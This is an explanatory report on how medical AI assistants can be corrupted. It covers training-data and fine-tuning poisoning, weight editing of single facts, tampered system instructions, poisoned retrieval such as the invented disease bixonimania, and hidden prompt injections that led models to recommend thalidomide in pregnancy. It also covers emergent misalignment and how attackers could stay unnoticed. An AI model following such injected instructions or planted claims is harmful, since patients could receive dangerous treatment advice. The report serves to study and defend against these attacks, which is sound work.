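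Poisoned and clean models scored about the same on five standard medical tests. Models this small usually do only slightly better than guessing on these tests, so their scores probably had little room to fall.

The team also tried three common remedies on poisoned models: an instruction to follow evidence-based medicine, retrieval from 23 million PubMed abstracts, and fine-tuning on 16,407 medical questions and answers. None significantly reduced the harm, although a check against a knowledge graph caught most of it. According to the paper's supplement, however, the models had not been trained to follow instructions or use retrieved text. A real assistant might respond better to the same remedies.

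Some accounts are wrong about which models the team poisoned. NYU Langone, the researchers' own hospital system, wrote that they had injected misinformation into "GPT-4 and LlaMA 2", but they poisoned neither. The team used GPT-4 to help with the knowledge-graph check, and LLaMA 2 appears only in an estimate of what a similar attack on a larger model would cost.

It is uncertain how well the experiment's results apply to today's assistants. The models were tiny by current standards and never went through post-training. They were also trained on a single dataset, which Carew calls a significant limitation. The fake articles went straight into the training data, without having to get past a crawler or filter.

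The LLaMA 2 estimate of 40,000 articles for under $100 assumed that the poison's share of the training text is what matters. By the same reasoning, poisoning a model trained on 15 trillion tokens would take 300,000 articles and cost about $750. If the absolute amount of poison matters instead, 2,000 articles might be enough, so writing the articles would cost very little either way. The experiment can't show which assumption is right, because the amount and the share varied together within each model size. One million tokens is at the low end of what Slocum and colleagues needed to teach a model one false fact. In the experiment, the tokens were probably spread over many false claims, on a subject with plenty of accurate text, which may be why the effect was small.

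### Malicious instructions and poisoned fine-tuning

Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) used warfarin and ibuprofen as the dangerous drug combination in *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*. They took 1,200 discharge notes from a public database of intensive-care patients and had GPT-4 shorten them. For each patient, they asked a model whether to recommend a COVID-19 vaccine, which drug to suggest and which tests were needed for a diagnosis.

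In one attack, the team added a line to the model's system instructions. Depending on the task, this line told the model to add both drugs to every patient's list, argue against the vaccine or order extra scans. In the other, the team fine-tuned the model on 1,000 of the notes, paired with the bad answers those instructions had produced. The fine-tuned model then gave bad answers without any suspicious instruction. The table shows how often each model recommended a dangerous drug combination for the remaining 200 or so patients.

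| Model | No attack | Malicious instruction | Fine-tuned on clean answers | Fine-tuned on poisoned answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.0% | 61.2% | 0.5% | 60.2% |
| GPT-4 | 0.5% | 80.6% | 1.0% | 77.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.0% | 86.0% | 5.5% | 94.5% |

Poisoned fine-tuning also worked on the other tasks, cutting GPT-4o's vaccine recommendations from 88% of patients to 20% and raising its MRI recommendations from 30% to 97%. The attacked models could also give plausible reasons for their answers. Yang and colleagues found that they recommended ibuprofen for patients with kidney disease and MRI scans for unconscious patients with pacemakers.

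Developers train these models to follow the operator's instructions, so it is not very surprising that they followed malicious ones. The experiment mainly shows that the models had no reliable check against dangerous instructions. Newer models did no better than older ones. However, all of them date from 2024 or earlier, and current assistants might refuse more often. The vaccine figures are hard to interpret for some models, because even without an attack GPT-4 recommended the vaccine to every patient and Llama 2 70B to only 8%.

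Poisoned fine-tuning took far more than a few bad examples. The figures in the table come from models trained only on bad answers, and the attack weakened as Yang and colleagues mixed in good ones. For CT scans and X-rays, the effect levelled off only when about 75% of the examples were poisoned. Souly and colleagues needed only 250 documents to create a backdoor activated by a trigger, but Yang and colleagues used no trigger, so every good answer contradicted the bad ones.

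A hospital that tested the poisoned GPT-4o on public exam questions would probably have accepted it. On MedQA, a set of questions from medical licensing exams, the version with the drug poison scored 80.2% and the clean version 80.8%. The gap was larger on PubMedQA, which asks about research abstracts, where the two scored 61.2% and 67.7%. Yang and colleagues call such differences negligible, which slightly understates the PubMedQA gap, but a hospital would have no clean version for comparison.

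Yang and colleagues found two possible warning signs. In Llama 3.3, the weights added by fine-tuning had larger values when more of the data was poisoned. The second sign was that rewording the questions lowered the success rate of the fine-tuning attack, by an average of 43% on GPT-4o and 17% on Llama 3.3. However, when the team included reworded questions in the poisoned training data, the reduction shrank to about 10% for GPT-4o and disappeared for Llama 3.3.

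### Changing one fact in the weights

An attacker who has a copy of a model's weights can edit them to change a single fact the model has learned. Han, Nebelung and colleagues did this by altering 1.1% of a model's weights (*Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, 2024).

Their method treats one layer of the model as a lookup table. When the model reads about a subject such as insulin, it produces a list of numbers called a key, *k*. The layer's weight matrix *W* turns the key into another list, the value *v*, so that *Wk* = *v*, and this value steers the model toward saying that insulin treats high blood sugar. The attacker searches for a different value, *v*′, that steers it toward low blood sugar instead, and then changes the matrix to

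*W*′ = *W* + (*v*′ − *v*)*u*ᵀ

Here *u* is a list of numbers that satisfies *u*ᵀ*k* = 1. Multiplying the new matrix by *k* gives *v* + (*v*′ − *v*) = *v*′, so the model now gives the false answer about insulin. For another subject with key *j*, the output changes by (*v*′ − *v*) times *u*ᵀ*j*. If the attacker picks *u* so that *u*ᵀ*j* is close to zero for most other keys, the model still answers other questions as before.

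Han and colleagues tested the method with 1,025 false biomedical statements on models of 6 to 8 billion parameters. The correct completion became less likely and the false one much more likely, even when the team reworded the prompt. The models' general ability to predict text did not change. The planted facts carried over less well to harder questions. When the team planted false statements related to questions from the US medical licensing exam, Llama 3 8B changed its answer 36% of the time.

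The edits also had side effects. After the team planted the claim that aspirin treats cancer, the model mentioned genes and chemotherapy more often. Han and colleagues argue that a planted fact would carry over into every model later fine-tuned from the corrupted one. This is plausible, but their test of persistence only repeated the question at the end of a conversation, which doesn't change the model's weights. The experiment doesn't show whether the false fact would survive further training, or whether the method works as well on much larger models.

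### How bad medical advice can affect the rest of a model

Fine-tuning a model on bad medical advice can make it misbehave in conversations unrelated to medicine. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues first reported it in 2025, in models they had fine-tuned to write insecure code.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI then found the same effect with health advice in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 questions and answers in each of several fields. Models trained on wrong answers gave malicious or unethical replies to unrelated questions, while models trained on correct answers did not. When a user wanted money quickly, a model trained on bad car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank or starting a Ponzi scheme. Subtly wrong answers had slightly more effect than absurd ones. In health, the effect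 appeared when only 25% of the training answers were subtly wrong, compared with 75% for insecure code.

Wang and colleagues searched the models for patterns of activity that had grown stronger during fine-tuning. The most influential pattern also appears when a model processes quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. They propose that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character during pretraining. A character who gives harmful medical advice is likely to be harmful in other ways too, so training that rewards the advice also brings out the character's other harmful behavior.

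The effect seems to be stronger in larger models. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, fine-tuned 12 open models with up to 671 billion parameters. Training on insecure code caused consistent misalignment in only two of them, but training on reckless medical advice caused it in all 12, and its severity increased with model size (a correlation of 0.90). Stopping training early usually prevented the misalignment from code, but the misalignment from medical advice appeared before the model had learned even half of the task. Part of this result comes from the test, whose questions concerned harm and safety, subjects directly related to reckless medical advice. Only seven of the 12 models also became less truthful on general questions.

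Misalignment that spreads beyond medicine is a problem for an attacker who wants to stay unnoticed. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), a model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 26.8% of the time on prompts outside that field. At that rate, someone who asked ten unrelated questions would have about a 96% chance of getting at least one misaligned answer. The answers are also likely to be conspicuous. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes earlier findings that models trained on incorrect advice tend to recommend harmful things outright, while those trained on insecure code tend to seek control.

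An attacker could try to confine the damage to medicine, but this is hard to do completely. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) cites a comparison of several training methods, none of which fully preserved the narrow misbehaviour while preventing the broad kind. Partial success may be enough, though. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), models trained on equal amounts of bad medical advice and ordinary chat showed almost no misalignment on unrelated questions.

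Later training on good examples can also hide a model's broad misbehaviour while part of the original fault remains. Wang and colleagues trained a model that had become misaligned from insecure code on about 120 examples of correct health advice, and it almost stopped misbehaving on general questions. Even after further training, it was more likely to write insecure code than a model retrained on good code. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) cites a later study that similarly found that misalignment no longer showed up in general tests but persisted on prompts resembling the original training data. Checks on a medical model therefore need to include detailed medical questions as well as tests of its general behaviour.

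Emergent misalignment may also be too unreliable to serve as a warning. *Activation Oracles* found little of it, and *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that it depended heavily on minor features of the training data. In its experiments, a few good examples at first seemed to correct a misaligned model almost immediately. Much of this effect depended on the length of the answers. After the researchers evened out the lengths, they could repeatedly push models into misalignment and back.

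The experiments also used large sets of varied bad advice, whereas an attacker may want to plant only one false claim about two drugs. A model could learn that claim as an ordinary mistaken fact, without any change in its general behaviour. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned models on narrow falsehoods like this but tested them only on medical tasks.

### Downloaded models, shared repositories and insiders

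Few hospitals train a language model from scratch. Han and colleagues expect that privacy requirements will lead many to run open models on their own computers. They describe a process in which a group downloads a model, fine-tunes it and uploads the result for others to use. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks* also notes that clinical researchers often build on shared models. Anyone along this chain can pass on a corrupted version.

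Han and colleagues suggest comparing a model's digital fingerprint with that of the official release, which would expose a doctored copy of a well-known model. The comparison is less useful for adapted models, because legitimate fine-tuning also changes the fingerprint, and it would not detect corruption in the official release itself.

*Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) draws on 41 earlier security studies to describe eight hypothetical attacks on health care. In one, a supplier's corrupted model reaches 50 to 200 institutions and goes unnoticed for more than a year. In another, a hospital uses ratings of its clinical assistant's answers to train the assistant further. An employee who helps to rate the answers adds 100 to 200 biased ratings to 1,000 to 5,000 others, so that the assistant starts to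 favour a particular drug. This requires no hacking, because rating the answers is part of the employee's job.

The detection times in these scenarios are expert guesses. Abtahi and colleagues also argue that 100 to 500 poisoned samples are enough to corrupt a model, regardless of the dataset's size. That is a reasonable reading of the research on backdoors, but Yang and colleagues' results suggest that an attack without a trigger needs a large share of the fine-tuning data. If a hospital fine-tunes its model on only a thousand or so examples, one trusted employee might be able to supply that share.

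A well-known case of tampering with a deployed assistant involved its instructions. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, began to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when answering questions about other subjects. Its developer, xAI, said that somebody had made an unauthorised change to Grok's system instructions early on 14 May, bypassing the company's review process. xAI promised to publish the instructions, tighten its reviews and monitor the bot around the clock.

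The change was unrelated to medicine, and users noticed it within hours because the replies were out of place. An instruction that applied only to questions about warfarin would have been much harder for people outside the company to spot. The company's existing review did not prevent this change, and the case shows that a widely used assistant's answers can change overnight without any change to the model.

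### How the routes compare

The ratings in this table are judgements based on the experiments and cases above.

| Route | Access needed | Precision | Durability | Chance of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False text in pretraining data | Ability to publish on the web | Low, since the harm can spread to other medical topics | Possibly years, if it survives post-training | Low, because the effect is small and hard to trace |
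| Poisoned fine-tuning | Control of the fine-tuning data, or a corrupted model that others adopt | High for a chosen kind of question | Until somebody retrains or replaces the model | Moderate, and higher if the bad advice is broad |
| Edited weights | A copy of the weights and a way to get others to use the edited version | Very high, down to single facts | Until somebody replaces the model, with survival through further training untested | Low in ordinary use, high if somebody checks the fingerprint |
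| Changed system instructions | An insider's permissions or a stolen account | High, and easy to adjust | Until somebody restores the old text | High once anybody reads the instructions or the log of changes |

The number of people affected also depends on where the attacker gets in. An edited model in a public repository affects only the organisations that download it and the patients they serve. To reach the hundreds of millions of people who use a leading assistant, the attacker would need access to the company that runs it or would have to rely on pretraining data, which gives the attacker the least control. For the man with the sore back, a changed instruction at that company is probably more dangerous than corrupted pretraining data. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, one added line made GPT-4o recommend a dangerous drug combination for most patients, while the million tokens of false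 vaccine text in Alber and colleagues' experiment had only a slight effect on a much smaller model.

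## False sources and hidden instructions read at the time of answering

An attacker who wants quick results can publish text for an assistant to read when a user asks a question, instead of corrupting the model's training. Very little text is sometimes enough. In the best-known medical case, several leading assistants described an invented eye disease as real within weeks of a research team posting a few fake pages about it.

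### How an assistant finds its sources

Suppose the man on warfarin asks about ibuprofen, and the assistant can search the web. If the model chooses to answer from its weights alone, as it may for a familiar question, a planted page has no effect. If it searches, it writes one or more queries, perhaps the names of the two drugs and the word "interaction", and a search engine returns a ranked list of pages. Software then copies passages from the top few into the model's context, which is all the text the model receives before it writes. The model bases its answer on those passages and its training, and usually adds links.

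A hospital's assistant may search a private collection of documents instead. Many such systems use an embedding model, which turns a piece of text into a long list of numbers, so that texts on similar subjects get similar lists. If *q* is the list for the question and *d* is the list for a stored passage, the software scores the passage by the cosine of the angle between them:

sim(*q*, *d*) = (*q* · *d*) / (|*q*| |*d*|)

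A score near 1 means the two texts are about much the same thing. The software keeps the highest-scoring passages, sometimes uses a second model to improve their order, and gives the best few to the model that writes the answer. The score doesn't measure truth. A passage claiming that warfarin and ibuprofen are safe together scores about as well as one warning against the combination, because both are about the same two drugs.

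A false page therefore has to get through two stages:

P(false answer) = P(page is retrieved) × P(model accepts the claim, once retrieved)

On a question about warfarin and ibuprofen, a false page is unlikely to reach the top ten search results. Even if it did, the assistant would be unlikely to repeat it, because the other nine pages and the model's training would contradict it. Both become more likely in a data void, where there are few reliable pages on the topic and the model has little knowledge of its own to set against the false one. Data voids may also explain some of the Pravda network's appearances in chatbots' answers.

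AI chatbots already retrieve pages from businesses with something to sell. Simon Fraser University's *New study warns of dangers behind AI chatbots and 'concerning' health advice* (2026) describes a test in which researchers asked six chatbots whether stem cells help with autism, Alzheimer's disease or cerebral palsy. The 540 queries, set in five cities, returned 5,025 links. Businesses selling treatments accounted for 23.4% of the links, and government and other public institutions for only 3.7%. The share of links from sellers was 53% for Meta's Llama, 28% for Gemini, 24% for ChatGPT, 8% for DeepSeek, 4% for Claude and 0.8% for Grok. The range is wide, so how a company chooses and ranks its sources probably matters a great deal.

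Some of the sellers' pages appear to exist only to attract search traffic. Roughly 200 of the commercial links (17.3%) led to clinics that offer a behavioural therapy for autism, not stem cells. The researchers had not asked about that therapy, and they believe the clinics wrote pages about stem cells to rank in related searches. However, the figures only count links, and a chatbot can link to a clinic while giving a cautious answer. The clinics may also have written the pages for ordinary search engines and reached the chatbots by accident.

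### Bixonimania

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, wanted to show students how a language model could present a loosely mentioned condition as an established disease. In spring 2024 her team invented bixonimania, a condition with sore, itchy eyes and discoloured eyelids, supposedly caused by blue light from screens. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, they published two blog posts on Medium and two papers on a preprint server, where researchers post work before peer review. The first post appeared in mid-March and the papers in late April and early May.

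The team made the papers easy to recognise as fakes. In an interview for Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström lists some of the clues. The lead author's name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, translates roughly as "the lying loser". The author's university and the city it is in do not exist. The authors write in the methods section that the whole paper is made up, including its 50 participants. They also thank colleagues on the Starship Enterprise and acknowledge money from the Sideshow Bob Foundation. The disease's name is also wrong for an eye condition, because "mania" is a psychiatric term.

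In April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot nevertheless called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini attributed it to too much blue light. ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms fitted. Perplexity, an AI search engine, also treated the disease as real, as Tangermann reports in *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI*. Some of these answers were to questions that named bixonimania, but others were to questions that mentioned only discoloured eyelids and blue light.

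Osmanovic Thunström told Scientific American that when she described only the symptoms, the assistants first suggested conjunctivitis, allergies and other real conditions. They suggested bixonimania only after she had ruled those out and mentioned spending a lot of time in front of a screen.

Two years later the answers were more cautious but still inconsistent. In March 2026, ChatGPT said that bixonimania was probably a made-up or fringe label. A few days later it described it as a proposed new subtype of periorbital melanosis (dark circles around the eyes). Copilot said that it was not a widely recognised diagnosis but still cited articles and case reports about it, according to *Should you trust an AI doctor?* (2026), a retelling of the case by the American Council on Science and Health, an advocacy group. OpenAI replied that its technology had become better at providing safe and accurate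 medical information.

Human researchers were fooled too. *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024) examined 250 real patients with dark circles at a hospital in India. Its discussion of screen time described bixonimania, with a reference, as "an emerging form" of the condition linked to blue light. The peer-reviewed journal *Cureus* published the article in November 2024 and retracted it at the end of March 2026, after *Nature* had asked about it. The retraction notice mentions "one reference to a fictitious disease".

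The citation gave the false claim a better source than it had started with. Osmanovic Thunström believes that this made the assistants more likely to treat the disease as real. ChatGPT's second answer from March 2026 contains a small hint of this. It used "periorbital melanosis", as Banchhor and colleagues did, while the title of one of the fake papers has "periorbital hyperpigmentation". The two terms are common synonyms, though, so the match could be a coincidence.

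### Did the assistants learn it or look it up?

Osmanovic Thunström designed the experiment to target AI training data. She knew that many developers rely on Common Crawl, so she posted the fabricated disease's name on several open sites. She attributed the papers to a university because universities rank highly as sources. The OECD's incident monitor also lists training data as a direct cause in its entry *AI Chatbots Spread False Medical Information After Experiment With Fabricated Disease*, though the text of that entry is AI-generated.

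Retrieval explains the April 2024 answers much better than training, which is a very unlikely explanation. The first blog post was at most six weeks old, and new web text usually takes many months to reach users through a newly trained model. GPT-4o-mini, for example, came out in July 2024 but was trained on text only up to October 2023. Copilot and Perplexity were built around web search, and Osmanovic Thunström noticed "immediately" that the assistants had picked up the blog posts. In the same interview, she mentions that today's assistants take in live information from the internet.

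Some of the answers may have had no source. In 2025 a team at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, gave language models fictional patient cases, each containing one made-up disease, symptom or test. Nobody had planted pages about these terms. The models still often explained them confidently, according to Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*. Medical Economics' *AI chatbots lack skepticism, repeat and expand on user-fed medical misinformation* (2025) gives a rate of up to 83% without safeguards. A one-line warning in the prompt reduced it considerably.

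Copilot's remark that bixonimania is intriguing and rare could be an invention of this kind, since a model could say that about any unfamiliar name. The better evidence is that models named bixonimania to users who had described blue light and discoloured eyelids without naming the disease. A model could not have come up with that word by chance, so it must have got it from the planted text.

By 2026 the assistants could have picked up the claim both in training and through web search. The fake papers had been online for nearly two years and the Cureus article for more than one, long enough for a newer model to have trained on them. But a model's weights normally stay the same from one day to the next, so the change in ChatGPT's answers within days suggests that its search results had changed or that its answers vary between attempts. To test whether a model had learned the claim in training,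 a researcher could switch off web search, describe the symptoms without naming the disease, and ask many times. If the name still came up, the model would have learned it in training.

### Why an established fact is harder to change

Bixonimania was a very easy case for an attacker. No reliable page about it existed, so anyone who searched for the name found only the team's own pages, and the model had learned nothing that contradicted them. The claim was also plausible, since people worry about screens and blue light, and it did not require readers to do anything dangerous. The American Council on Science and Health notes that Gemini advised seeing an ophthalmologist.

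None of these conditions holds for warfarin and ibuprofen, so the experiment is poor evidence that four pages could make an assistant drop a well-known warning. It is better evidence about other data voids, such as a supplement that only its manufacturer describes. A real attacker would also leave out the jokes, although these evidently made little difference. One possible reason is that the model never received the acknowledgements, because retrieval software usually gives it passages rather than whole papers.

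News coverage and an encyclopedia article have since filled the data void around bixonimania by explaining that the disease is a hoax. An assistant that searches for the name will probably find them. An attacker's false claim about an obscure drug would be unlikely to get as much coverage.

### How readily models accept false clinical text

After getting a page retrieved, an attacker still needs the model to accept its false claims. Omar and colleagues tested something close to this second step in a February 2026 study for *The Lancet Digital Health*, by putting false medical claims directly into models' prompts. According to Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, they used three kinds of text: real hospital discharge summaries with a single false recommendation added, health myths from Reddit, and 300 short clinical scenarios. The false recommendation in one summary was for a patient with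 bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk, according to HLTH's *Mount Sinai Study* (2026).

The models accepted the false claims about 32% of the time overall and almost 47% of the time in discharge summaries, according to Open Source For You's *Clinical Language Bias Exposes Safety Gaps Across Open Source Medical AI Systems*. They accepted them less often in Reddit posts. Eyal Klang, one of the senior authors, told HealthExec in *Large-language AI models aren't immune to medical misinformation* that the way a claim was written mattered more than whether it was correct. *Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation* (2026) calls this effect "clinical language shielding".

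Accounts of the study's size differ. Mount Sinai, where several of the authors work, mentions nine leading models and more than a million prompts, while most others give 20 models and 3.4 million prompts. *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation* reports that larger models tended to be harder to fool, with exceptions. The average across models may therefore overstate the risk for users of the largest assistants.

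A model has some reason to trust a discharge summary, since a doctor normally writes it and other staff also take it at face value. The test also gave the model a false claim with no competing source. This resembles a hospital assistant reading one patient's record, or a web search on a topic with few reliable sources, more than a search on warfarin, where the model would receive several passages that disagree.

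As a rough illustration of the formula above, suppose a false page about an obscure drug turns up in 80% of searches and the model accepts it 47% of the time. The user would get the false answer in about 38% of cases. If a false page about warfarin turned up in 2% of searches and the model accepted it 10% of the time, the figure would be 0.2%. Only the 47% comes from an experiment, and the other inputs are invented.

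### Poisoning a medical document collection

An attacker could place false material in the collection that a medical system searches. Zuo, Liu and colleagues (2025) simulated this in *How to make Medical AI Systems safer?*, using a method they call MedThreatRAG. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means answering from retrieved material.) To answer a question about a chest X-ray, their system looked up similar X-rays and their written reports in a database, and a model used these to write the answer.

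In their scenario, the attacker can't see inside the model or edit existing records but can add new ones through routine updates. They tried three kinds of false record: real images paired with reports that reversed the correct finding, synthetic X-rays made with an image generator, and a combination of the two in which image and report subtly contradicted each other. The false records made up 15% or 35% of the material.

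Zuo and colleagues scored the answers by F1, which combines precision *P* (how many of the findings that the model reports are correct) and recall *R* (how many of the true findings it reports):

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

The table shows F1 scores out of 100 for two models on two public chest X-ray collections, IU X-ray and MIMIC-CXR. The poisoned rows show results for the combined attack.

| Database | LLaVA-Med-1.5, IU X-ray | LLaVA-Med-1.5, MIMIC-CXR | Qwen-VL, IU X-ray | Qwen-VL, MIMIC-CXR |
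|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.00 | 88.37 | 53.63 | 75.54 |
| Clean | 79.02 | 91.45 | 72.46 | 85.98 |
| 15% poisoned | 59.26 | 80.99 | 65.24 | 78.25 |
| 35% poisoned | 51.36 | 74.93 | 57.35 | 68.19 |

The largest fall was from 79.02 to 51.36. That is 27.66 percentage points, or 35% of the original score, not "up to 27.66%" as the paper's abstract puts it. In three of the four columns, the model scored lower with a database containing 35% false records than with no database. Hospitals often add retrieval to make a model more accurate, so this kind of attack can turn a safety measure into a source of errors.

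The experiment is less informative about what an attacker could achieve in practice. The paper calls 35% a minimal amount of poisoning, but few outsiders could supply a third of a hospital's records. It also concludes that a single false record can steer the answers, although its results cover only the 15% and 35% rates. False reports at 15% raised LLaVA-Med's F1 on MIMIC-CXR from 91.45 to 92.62 while its accuracy fell by eight points, which is hard to explain. Both models are small and old by current standards. The scores measure general damage, so they can't show whether an attacker could make the system give one chosen wrong answer to one kind of patient.

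A targeted attack might need far fewer records. The software gives the model only the handful of passages that most closely match each question. If someone asked about a rare drug combination, a few false records about it could be all the model receives, even if they made up a tiny fraction of the database. This follows from how retrieval works, but Zuo and colleagues did not test it.

### Hidden instructions

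Prompt injection gives the model instructions rather than false evidence. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* (2026) distinguishes direct injection, in which the user types the instruction, from indirect injection, in which the instruction is in material such as an email or a patient's file.

Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, point out that an attacker can hide an instruction in an image or in a file's metadata, the background information stored with it. This is a concern for models that read scans and scanned documents, and a doctor looking at the same image may see nothing odd.

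The most detailed test with medical advice is *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (Lee, Jun and colleagues, *JAMA Network Open*, December 2025). It uses 12 scenarios in which a patient talks to an assistant. The attacker's aim ranged from selling red ginseng to people with diabetes to having the assistant recommend thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, to a pregnant woman with nausea.

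Each conversation had six turns. The patient described a complaint, the model asked about it, and the patient requested a treatment. Software added hidden text to this request before it reached the model. The researchers recorded whether the model recommended the dangerous treatment in the fourth turn. The patient then asked whether the treatment was safe, and the researchers checked whether the model still recommended it in the sixth.

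The attacks used two kinds of hidden text. For seven of the scenarios, the text steered the model toward the product with arguments tailored to the patient. For the five most dangerous, the text supplied invented guidelines or fake summaries of research. These attacks combined hidden instructions with false evidence, and a web page could contain both.

The team ran each scenario three times with the hidden text and three times without it on each of three small commercial models, for a total of 216 conversations.

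| Model | Dangerous advice when attacked | Still giving it after the safety question |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 36 of 36 | 30 of 36 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 36 of 36 | 31 of 36 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 30 of 36 | 14 of 36 |
| All three | 102 of 108 (94.4%) | 75 of 108 (69.4%) |

Without the hidden text, the models gave the dangerous advice in 4 of 108 conversations. Claude 3 Haiku refused to recommend thalidomide all three times, and its other three refusals concerned opioids for a cough or flu-like illness. Asking "is this safe?" helped some patients but not most, as the drop from 94.4% to 69.4% shows.

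The paper's success rate of 91.7% (33 of 36) for the most harmful scenarios is probably wrong, though news reports and later articles are likely to repeat it. That category has five scenarios and therefore 45 attacked conversations. The next category down has four scenarios and therefore 36 conversations, but the paper gives its rate as 93.3% (42 of 45). The two figures seem to have been swapped. The refusals confirm this, since the three for thalidomide would leave 42 successes in 45 conversations. The correction raises the rate for the most harmful scenarios only slightly, to 93.3%.

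### Stronger models and a different way in

In October 2025, Lee and colleagues repeated the thalidomide scenario with three leading models. This time the software added the hidden text to the patient's first message, and the researchers followed the conversation for four turns. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended the drug in all five attempts, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet in four of five. None recommended it without the attack. In the one failed attempt, Claude's replies at first included the injected content, but Claude then corrected itself.

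Each model was tested only five times, so one that recommended the drug every time could have a true rate as low as about 48% (the lower end of a 95% confidence interval). Claude 3 Haiku had resisted this scenario and Claude 4.5 Sonnet mostly did not, but the attack had changed between the two tests, so this doesn't show that newer models are weaker. The result does rule out small size as the only reason the small models failed. Developers have since replaced all six models, and the figures may not apply to their successors.

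The experiment simulated a malicious browser extension or similar software that changes the user's message on its way to the model. An attacker with that much control over someone's browser could often change the displayed answer too, in which case the model's resistance to the attack would make no difference. The attack also requires compromising each victim's device, so it would not reach all of an assistant's users at once.

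An instruction in a web page could reach many more people than Lee and colleagues' attack, because the attacker has to plant it only once. But it would probably succeed less often. Their text arrived as part of the user's message, which a model should normally follow, whereas developers try, with incomplete success, to train models not to follow instructions in fetched pages. The researchers also used the models directly, without the extra filters that a consumer product may have. Their experiment supports the conclusion that a model's medical knowledge is not enough to stop it from giving lethal or disabling advice when its context contains the right text, which is narrower than their own conclusion that it is too early to let patients use such assistants.

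For the man with the sore back, the hidden text could also be in a document in his connected medical records. Companies have already used hidden instructions to plant preferences in assistants' memory, where they can affect later conversations.

### Compared with poisoned training

Attacks through retrieval are faster and take less effort. The Gothenburg team needed four documents and a few weeks, whereas planting a false claim in pretraining data might take tens of thousands of comments and months of waiting. An attacker who relies on retrieval can also ask the assistant the question every day to see whether the page is working, and rewrite it if not.

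These attacks work quickly, but they can be discovered. When an assistant cites its sources, a journalist or the company can trace a false answer to the page behind it. A suspicious user can also follow the link, though few may bother. Jeremy Snyder, who led the Simon Fraser study, told the university that the chatbots present information as a kind of ground truth, with a small link to a source that looks reputable. A hidden instruction is harder to trace because the page that carries it may have nothing to do with the answer. The company can still check its logs to see what the model read.

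The company can block the page once it has found it, but that works only if the claim appears nowhere else. The preprint server took down both fake papers, but by then the Cureus article had repeated the claim under the names of real doctors, and that article was not retracted for 16 months. A page that stays online that long may also end up in a training set, and blocking it then no longer helps.

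## How a false claim or bad habit passes from one AI system to another

A false medical claim could spread among AI systems much as a meme spreads among people. One system would write it, and a second would accept it and repeat it where a third would find it. AI systems can copy from each other in three main ways: they read web pages that other AI systems wrote, developers train them on other models' output, and agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with tools) read each other's work. The claim usually loses some of its content along the way, and it stops spreading if it loses too much.

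### AI-written pages on the web

In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimate that about 24% of the pages in Common Crawl in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited. They ran detection software on 5.1 million pages from 2019 to 2026 and corrected for the software's mistakes. The share has grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year over the previous two years.

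*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) gives a lower figure of 10% for English-language pages in July 2026. The study used one of the same detectors but did not correct for its errors, which may explain part of the gap. Many web pages are also older than ChatGPT. Among pages published since ChatGPT's release, the share is 35%, according to the Pew Research Center's account of its methods.

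Academic and government sites contain much less AI text than other sites. Bestvater and colleagues found signs of it on only about 1% of .edu and .gov pages in 2026. Visokay and colleagues estimate 11.6% for the most central sites, judged by the links they receive, and 27.5% for the least central. Search engines tend to favour well-linked sites, so assistants probably retrieve AI text less often than its share of the web suggests. In a data void, where few pages cover a topic, they may have only obscure sites to choose from.

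AI text isn't necessarily false. Index.vn's *Conspiracy theory is becoming reality* describes a study that found no increase in verifiable false claims on newly published websites. The figures above show how much AI text other systems could copy, but not how often a false claim persists after copying.

In *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether false claims survive on a small simulated web. In the main experiments, one agent promoted an invented claim and five others judged whether to accept it. In each round, the agents searched the web, read each other's messages and updated their private notes. Any agent that accepted the claim also published an article supporting it. The team used 540 claims and ten models.

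When asked directly, no model accepted more than 9.1% of the claims. After ten rounds, acceptance ranged from 33.7% to 96.0%, depending on the model and which agents could message each other. In a separate test on two small models, the team silenced the promoter after five rounds but left its articles online. Acceptance changed by less than one percentage point over the next five rounds. Adding articles that refuted the claim reduced acceptance from 84.4% to 57.1%, and sending a correction to every agent reduced it to 27.8%.

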